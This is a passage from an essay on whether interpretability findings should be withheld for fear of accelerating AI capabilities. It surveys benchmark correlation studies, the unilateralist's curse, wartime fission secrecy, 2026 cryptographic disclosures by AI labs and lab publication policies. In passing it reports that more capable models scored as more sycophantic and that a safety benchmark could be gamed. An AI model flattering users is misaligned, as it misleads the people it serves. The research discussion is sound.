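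Researchers could follow signs like these from year to year. Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post discussed an inexpensive survey that would ask machine-learning engineers which reading made them better at their jobs. Both were willing to bet on whether any of Chris Olah's interpretability work would make the top ten. If interpretability papers rose up such a list, the field would probably be getting more useful for capabilities, though engineers might not know where ideas they had picked up second-hand came from.

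### Measuring safety and capability separately

In a forum argument over whether safety research can be separated from capabilities research, one participant proposed measuring a method's effect on both. A researcher applies the method to a model and records both a safety score, such as how well the method detects hidden backdoors, and general capability, such as average accuracy on standard tests. If safety improves and capability doesn't, the method has no capability externality that the tests can detect.

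Goodfire's use of probes as rewards would pass this test, since it reduced false statements and barely changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks. But this result applies only to the model Goodfire trained, and another developer could use the same method to reward something else. The test can't be applied to much interpretability research, because describing a circuit doesn't produce a changed model to compare with the original.

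The test also needs a safety score that measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for such scores in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and found the single combination of scores that varied most between models. It explained about 71% of the variation, so they used it as an overall capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything under 40% as low.

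| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models that know more than their supervisors | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoidance of stereotypes | −37.3 |
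| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |

A method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may simply have made the model better informed. By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, so a method might improve the sycophancy score by making the model worse at everything. This is another reason to record both numbers.

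A benchmark's scoring formula can affect its correlation with capabilities as much as its subject does. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One standard measure of calibration error had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards correct answers. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

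Newer studies have found the same problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. One bias question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly.

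Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to agree with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things. A group running the two-score test should therefore use several safety benchmarks with different formats.

It should also use many models if it checks those benchmarks itself. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were safe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score, but among 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. The benchmark's headline score was also easy to game. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

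Safety and capability don't always improve together, so a good version of the test could detect a difference between them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training agents specifically for safety made them much less vulnerable than general scaling would predict.

### Writing GPT-2 by hand

Lucius Bushnaq's standard for proper alignment is enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand. Bushnaq expects the same understanding to bring large capability gains, so meeting the standard can also serve as a warning sign.

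A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post described a similar standard for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Researchers would have to understand its play well enough to replace its neural network with ordinary code. The commenter thought that tools incapable of anything remotely like this were quite safe to publish, but also not much help with alignment.

A single yes-or-no test would come too late, but researchers could measure progress by replacing one part of a model at a time with hand-written code and checking how much of that part's contribution the code recovers. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 with the original part, 3.5 with the part removed and 3.1 with the code in its place. The code then recovers 0.4 of the 0.5 that the part contributed, or 80%. Repeating this for every part would give a rough figure for how much of the model people can explain, and a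 sudden rise in that figure would be a warning.

Refining the scale wouldn't fix one weakness, which is that useful knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to total knowledge. The rule that an induction head follows fits in a line or two of code, yet knowing it was enough to influence H3 when researchers could explain almost nothing else in a large model. AI agents create another difficulty, because an agent might write code that imitates a part of the model perfectly without any person learning why it works.

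The case for publishing also changes near the top of the scale. One commenter asked whether researchers should publish a tool that explained every mechanism in a network in plain terms. Another replied that the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up the field's progress, and that this reason would no longer apply if somebody had more or less completed that work.

### An experiment before publication

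A group could also find out what its finding is worth by trying to build a better model with it. The experiment might go like this:

1. The group writes down which abilities the finding could affect and how large a gain would lead it to withhold the result.
2. It shows the finding to a few engineers who agree to keep it secret. A second team gets the same time and computing budget without the finding, since any competent team will improve a model somewhat.
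3. Both teams train small models on the same data, with the same number of parameters, and repeat each run from several random starting points.
4. They do this at three or more sizes and convert the differences in loss into compute-equivalent gains.
5. The group checks whether the gain shrinks or grows with size.

A gain from interpretability research that shrinks as compute increases is reassuring, but one that grows calls for more caution than its size alone would justify, because the transformer's advantage over older networks also grew with compute.

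Such an experiment takes researchers much less work than it did in 2023, because AI agents can write the code and run the comparisons. But the agents are probably worse than good engineers at thinking of unexpected uses for a finding. A group that relies on a frontier company's agents would also have to send the secret finding to that company.

A group could estimate how often interpretability research produces a significant gain by running the experiment on a random sample of findings that are already public, without relying on researchers' opinions of their own work. If it tested 60 findings and none produced such a gain, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4.9%. To get that bound below 1%, the level at which publishing by default stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example, it would need to test 299 findings and see no such gain. That would take many training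 runs, but several organisations could divide them up without revealing any secrets.

### Why a null result settles little

Small models may show no gain from a finding even when large ones would. Suppose a finding's benefit is measured as a multiplier on compute, which is 1 (no gain) in the smallest model and grows by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier is 1.21 after two increases and 1.95 after seven. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a multiplier of 1.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.5%, which could easily be hidden by random variation between training runs.

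Some mechanisms also need a minimum model size or amount of training. One-layer transformers can't form induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified setting with two-layer transformers, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Going from 512 tokens to 4,096 would multiply that time by 64. A team that trained briefly on long texts might stop before the head had formed and conclude that the mechanism was no use.

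The engineers may also measure the wrong thing. Qwen's gate, for example, helped most on texts longer than those used in training, which a standard comparison of loss would have missed. They may also try the wrong use, and a few weeks in secret is not much time to find the right one. A null result therefore rules out a large gain only for the uses and sizes they tried.

Small experiments can also overstate how much a change will affect large models. Olsson and colleagues used a smeared key to make induction heads easier to form, and it changed small models more than large ones.

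### Would the tests have caught induction heads and attention sinks?

Readers of the induction-head study could already have seen reasons for caution in March 2022. Olsson and colleagues studied a sudden change in training partly because dangerous behaviour might also appear suddenly. But they also wrote that in-context learning had changed the economics of training, since one large model could now do many tasks, and proposed that induction heads explained most in-context learning. By Hobbhahn and Chan's standard, the study was a good candidate for a private draft because it gave a basic insight into one of the most valuable abilities of language models. Kross's rules would have classed it as dangerous because it described a mechanism without offering a reliable way to control models.

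The two-score test could have been applied only to the smeared key, which gave one-layer models an ability they had lacked. The study measured no improvement in safety, so the test, strictly applied, would have counted the smeared key as a pure capability gain, though in models too small for anyone to use. Bushnaq's marker was far from being met, since researchers had a nearly complete account only of models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs.

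The result of a training experiment would have depended on who ran it. Engineers who worked on transformers would probably have tried the smeared key in bigger models. Induction heads form in those models within the first 1% to 2% of training anyway, so making them form at once could have saved only about that much compute. Engineers who worked on substitutes for attention that need less compute might have noticed something more useful, a simple task for testing their layers. People were already looking for such substitutes, so a careful group could have thought to consult an engineer working on one. But the H3 paper took nine months to appear, and a short experiment might still have found nothing.

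The attention-sink paper of 2023 looks different because Xiao and colleagues had no safety goal. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's comparison of alignment benefits with capability gains, the paper had little benefit to alignment, so even a small capability gain would be a reason not to circulate it widely. Its method, StreamingLLM, also greatly sped up work on very long texts. With StreamingLLM, a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 71.3% of a long stream of easy science questions, compared with 3.6% when its cache held only recent tokens. However, the model also got 71.3% when it answered each question separately, so the method preserved an existing ability rather than adding one. Kross would probably still have called the work dangerous, given the reply about making models more efficient to use.

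Xiao and colleagues had run part of the training experiment themselves by comparing small models with and without a special sink token. Both kinds of model did about equally well on standard tests, so a reviewer would have recorded a null result at a single model size. The reviewer would also have known that secrecy could achieve little, because the paper cites two other groups that had described related effects that year.

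| Test | Induction heads (2022) | Attention sinks (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential publishing | Caution: basic insight into a valuable ability | Caution: little safety benefit |
| Kross's rules | Dangerous | Dangerous, if efficient use counts |
| Safety and capability scores | Capability gain in one-layer models | No safety score to compare |
| GPT-2 by hand | Far off | Far off |
| Training experiment | Little gain in transformers, unclear for other designs | No gain at 160 million parameters |

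The tests based on judgement would have raised an alarm about both papers, while the experiments mostly would not have. Those alarms look false, since the gains that followed were modest. This comparison can reveal false alarms, but it can't show how often any of these tests would miss a large capability gain, because no published interpretability finding has yet brought one.

### Who should decide?

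Authors are badly placed to judge their own findings, because they usually want to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan advise anyone who is unsure to ask someone more senior, but that doesn't help much if the senior person has the same employer and the same incentives. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how strong those incentives are at Anthropic. One suspected that its interpretability team wanted to impress the colleagues most excited by better models, while another thought the team probably chose its research with almost complete freedom. Kross raised a related worry about sharing a finding only with a few leading developers, who are best able to turn it into a stronger model.

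Even groups with good judgement and good intentions can publish too readily if several of them hold the same finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which every member of a group wants what is best for everyone and any member can take an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The group acts too often because the action happens even if only the most optimistic member favours it.

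Suppose publishing a finding would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each group's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group will wrongly think publication is good if its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If five groups have the finding, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%.

The next table compares some ways for the five groups to decide.

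| How the groups decide | Chance of harmful publication (%) |
|---|---|
| Each group decides alone | 58 |
| One group never publishes, and the other four each decide alone | 50 |
| Each group publishes only if its estimate is above 1 | 11 |
| All five accept a majority vote | 3 |
| Four accept a majority vote, and the fifth decides alone | 17 |

Withholding a finding hardly helps if only one of the five groups does it, because the finding becomes public if any other group publishes it. An agreement among all five to withhold it helps a great deal, but most of that benefit is lost if one group doesn't join.

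Voting has a drawback in this case, because the groups have to discuss the secret to vote on it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs no communication. Each group can ask what it would believe if every other group had judged the finding more harshly, and require a higher estimate of its value before acting. In their example, where actions are equally likely to be good or bad, the best cutoff for that estimate rises from 0.54 with two groups to 1 with four.

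The curse also works in reverse when any one reviewer can block publication. With five reviewers, a finding with a true value of +1 has a 58% chance of staying secret. A review panel should therefore vote rather than give each member a veto. Members should write down their estimates before they talk, because a vote corrects errors only if the errors are at least partly independent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes that the curse is a problem. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that another rule against acting alone would slow progress of every kind. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, though they suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.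 They also point out that modern science rewards those who publish first, so researchers now face pressure to publish.

The post makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals cause few of the leaks. Interpretability doesn't fit that exception well, because its dangers are uncertain and most of the people who might publish mean no harm. But the model also assumes that everyone wants the common good, which is not entirely true of interpretability. A company that expects to profit from publishing a finding, or from building it into a product that others can study, will tend to overestimate the finding's value, and the chance that the company acts alone will then be higher than 15.9%.

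## What has happened when researchers withheld their work?

The best-known case is nuclear fission. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing on it, but a French team had already published one of the crucial results. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and kept their methods secret. In both cases the details stayed private for a time, but outsiders noticed the secrecy. AI safety organisations have tried milder arrangements, but outsiders can judge the results of only a few.

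### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, asked for secrecy about nuclear research before there was much to keep secret. From 1933 he had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists disliked the proposal and thought a chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. He feared that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late, and Soares had much the same worry about interpretability.

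News that neutrons can split uranium reached New York in January 1939. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

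On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. According to Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard suggested that perhaps physicists should hold back, admitted that they had reached no conclusion, and promised a cable if they did. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a much firmer message, that nobody should publish on the subject if fission turned out to release neutrons. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

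The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was part of scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

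At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a definite plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a team in Washington that had also observed neutrons. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

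Joliot called the plan reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington team's work. Szilard replied that this work was harmless. The team had seen only delayed neutrons, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot answered that he wanted to publish.

Joliot and his colleagues had other reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

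On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy, and the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

### The agreement among American journals

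After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for withholding their work, because they had not yet made their names. The government committee on uranium left decisions about secrecy to the physicists.

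In the spring of 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element physicists later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, describing the first step of this process. They had not seen its connection with fission.

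Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had started writing to journal editors with a plan for voluntary censorship. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history published in 1945, describes the procedure. When editors were unsure about a paper, they sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to a six-member subcommittee that included him, then told the editors its decision. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit.

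Smyth judged the arrangement very successful. It was still nominally running in June 1945, although by then most physicists had joined war work and few had papers to submit. It had begun about 16 months after Szilard wrote to Joliot and five years after Szilard's first proposal. It took the war to persuade the physicists. As France was falling, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

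### Did hiding the graphite result matter?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked him to. German physicists later rejected graphite, a form of carbon, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Weart therefore suggests that publishing the result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

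The usual explanation for the German decision is a mistake by the physicist Walther Bothe in January 1941. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives this account. Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through graphite and got about 35 centimetres, where the correct figure was about 50. The formula he used was

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²),

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume, S measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and L is the distance they spread. A shorter distance therefore means more absorption. Bothe's result was 9.2 millibarns, a unit for the effective size of an atom as a target.

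Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to find out how much of this came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon, for which Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3. Bothe did not know that boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, can escape as the graphite burns.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, recalculated the wartime results with modern data. Both sides had used too low a value of S, which made their absorption figures too high. But the corrected figures still differ greatly between the German graphite and the American kinds Fermi tested.

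| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American AGOT graphite | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

The researchers conclude that Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke. Siemens had used imported American coke until the supply stopped in January 1940, and heating graphite to purify it does not remove boron. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that impurities were to blame, but they would still have had to find a purer raw material. Keeping the figure secret probably mattered less than people have traditionally thought.

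Secrecy also had drawbacks. Several months after Bothe's experiment, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron. German scientists sent their reports to the army, which decided who received them, and Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's results directly. With those results and a better value of S, he could have calculated almost the same absorption for carbon as the Americans used. British scientists and the French team that had escaped to England also thought carbon was an unlikely moderator, so American secrecy may have held back allies too.

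### How silence gave the secret away

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb. He had noticed that recent physics journals from America, Britain and Germany did not mention fission, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in *Physics Today*. Flerov concluded, correctly, that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret.

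Flerov's letter may not have changed much. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and a review in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that it would have made a difference by itself. But Flerov didn't need a spy to discover that a project existed, because Breit's committee had hidden the results so thoroughly that he could infer it from their absence.

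If a well-known interpretability team stopped publishing altogether, its rivals would probably notice within months and might guess which of its earlier papers to follow up. Researchers could avoid this by continuing to publish harmless work while keeping dangerous findings private.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic published the first of the year's cryptographic discoveries in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The company said that neither attack affected any system in use.

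*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The discussions started in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

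Before any announcement, there was speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. Cook (2026) mentioned it on 28 November in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* and gave a reason to doubt it. Four days later, US agencies revealed that such results existed. Three agencies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA), in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

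The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier, before people online began claiming that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

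On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also brought forward their own systems' switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027, but did not announce a pause.

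The companies' joint statement gave defenders a reason to act without telling attackers what to do, but it left users unable to judge their own risk. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The companies did not say whether the kind of mathematics Bitcoin depends on was weak or safe. On the afternoon of the statement, Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% and then fell back.

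Outsiders could in principle check some findings of this kind without learning the method. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys and sign chosen messages. A company that wanted to hide such code could let a sceptic choose a message and then forge a signature on it. Subtler attacks, which only reduce the work of breaking a cipher, are harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement, and the proof would normally reveal the method.

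### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports temporarily withholding details of discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that defenders have time to respond. She wants AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers to coordinate in such cases (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself.

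Goldwasser argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades trying to break it in public. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

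Her argument applies only partly to interpretability. As in cryptography, rivals can rediscover a finding about neural networks, and secret research loses outside criticism. But further cryptography research lets defenders replace a weak algorithm before someone attacks it, and the replacement standards already existed in December 2026. There is no such remedy for a discovery that makes AI cheaper to train. If more interpretability research mainly produces such discoveries, slowing that research could still gain time.

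### What AI safety organisations tried

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the most sweeping attempt to withhold research. In November 2018 Soares, who then led it, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result private unless they decided that releasing it would do enough good, whereas most scientists publish unless they have a reason not to. MIRI hoped its researchers would think more freely if they did not have to prepare their ideas for outsiders, and it worried that real progress might also help people build more capable AI.

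Two years later MIRI said the main research programme it had been keeping private had largely failed, and began to wind it down. It has since turned mostly to policy and public communication, including the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. Outsiders never saw most of the private research, so they could not point out mistakes and can learn little from it now. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, though, since ambitious research often fails even when it is published.

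In 2022 Conjecture, the AI safety company that warned against dismissing small capability gains, published a policy on infohazards, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. The policy sorted information into three levels: secret, for named individuals only; private, for a chosen group such as the company's staff; and public, for anyone. This resembles differential publishing but adds rules about who is responsible for a secret. Conjecture still published interpretability research after adopting the policy, including an early study of sparse autoencoders in December 2022.

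Soares's proposed network would need similar rules across many organisations. Nobody appears to have announced such a network. If researchers have built one quietly, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether it works.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al., 2023) reviewed how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous information, and recommended three measures for AI companies. A review board with members from safety and security teams would consider catastrophic risks. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about those risks before publishing. They would also store withheld findings in a private archive that records the date, to protect their claim to a discovery, much as Szilard and Breit had planned.

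### What AI companies do now

Google DeepMind has the most definite publication rule that outsiders know of. *On closed-door AI safety research* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. These concerns are commercial, and a paper that made Gemini look bad might be one that safety researchers needed.

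OpenAI seems to decide case by case whether to publish research. A former policy researcher said that the hurdles to publication were growing and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. The same person said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway, which may help companies whose staff live near one another.

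Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, according to Wasil and colleagues. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a prominent employee described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially. Its writer's impression was that, in practice, Anthropic weighs the benefit of publishing against the commercial cost and the risk that others will use the result for capabilities, and leans towards publishing. These are private recollections, and Anthropic has not always leaned that way, as its redactions in METR's report show.

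No large AI company appears to have adopted a public rule specifically for publishing interpretability research in 2025 or 2026. Separating safety research from capabilities research doesn't settle what to publish, because the same finding can belong to both. According to the forum post, a company might rightly withhold some safety research, such as interpretability techniques that point to ways of optimising a model.

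Anthropic's interpretability team also seems to have published no criteria for what it would keep private. It has been fairly open in practice, releasing long accounts of induction heads, features and circuits, and making its circuit-tracing tools freely available in 2025. But outsiders see only what the team releases, so they can't tell how often it withholds something.

### Which arrangement protects what?

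| Arrangement | What it protects | Who can check the finding | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted circle (Szilard's plan, Soares's network) | The finding, while members can still discuss it | Members | One group refuses to join, or a member leaks |
| Review before publication (Breit's committee) | Details in papers that editors recognise as sensitive | Reviewers | Authors and editors miss a paper's importance, or silence reveals the secret |
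| Embargo (Google DeepMind) | A head start of fixed length | Colleagues at first, everyone later | Rivals find the result sooner, or the company uses it in the meantime |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Information given to named people | Signatories, such as auditors | Outsiders rediscover the result, or former staff reuse the idea |
| Announcement without methods (Anthropic and OpenAI) | The method, while others can prepare | Anyone given access, or everyone if a safe demonstration exists | Rumours spread, and rivals learn that the result is possible |

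The last failure would matter a great deal for interpretability. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to announce that some cryptography was weak, because its users could switch to something else. If a company announced that interpretability had cut its training costs to a tenth, other developers could do little to protect the public with that information, and would mainly learn where to look for similar savings.

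Each reader added to a trusted circle may catch a mistake but may also leak the finding. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 26% with 30 readers and 95% with 300. A small circle is therefore best for findings that its members can test thoroughly by themselves, which they usually can't do with an explanation of how a model works.

Legal agreements would help most where someone could prove a breach, as with a leaked document, which is easy to recognise. A breach would be harder to prove if an engineer learned which computation a model performs badly, then moved to another company and fixed it there, because the engineer could plausibly claim to have thought of the improvement independently.

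None of these arrangements stops a company from using its own discovery. An embargo may even encourage this, because it gives the company six months of exclusive use. Soares's network is the only one in the table that includes a promise not to use what members learn, and it would need a way to check members' training runs.

### How interpretability differs from fission and cryptography

Fission depended on a few measurable quantities, such as the number of neutrons released and the number that carbon absorbs. Few laboratories could measure them, and the physicists knew which governments they feared. But the bomb relied on several discoveries, which Weart lists, rather than a single secret. Scientists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out independently that a reactor was feasible if they could find a suitable moderator.

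The cryptographic findings are narrower still, because a weakness affects particular algorithms, and the people who rely on those algorithms can eventually stop using them. Very few companies had models that could find these weaknesses, so a government could privately ask all of them to pause.

Interpretability researchers work in universities, small nonprofits and companies, and anyone can experiment on a downloadable model. Their findings have mostly influenced other engineers by suggesting a test or a problem to work on, as the induction-head study did for H3. The closest parallel from 1940 is McMillan and Abelson's paper, because they did not see how their result affected someone else's problem. Turner had already connected the result to that problem, so the physicists around Szilard recognised the danger as soon as they read the paper. A committee screening interpretability papers would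 have no list of missing steps to compare them with.
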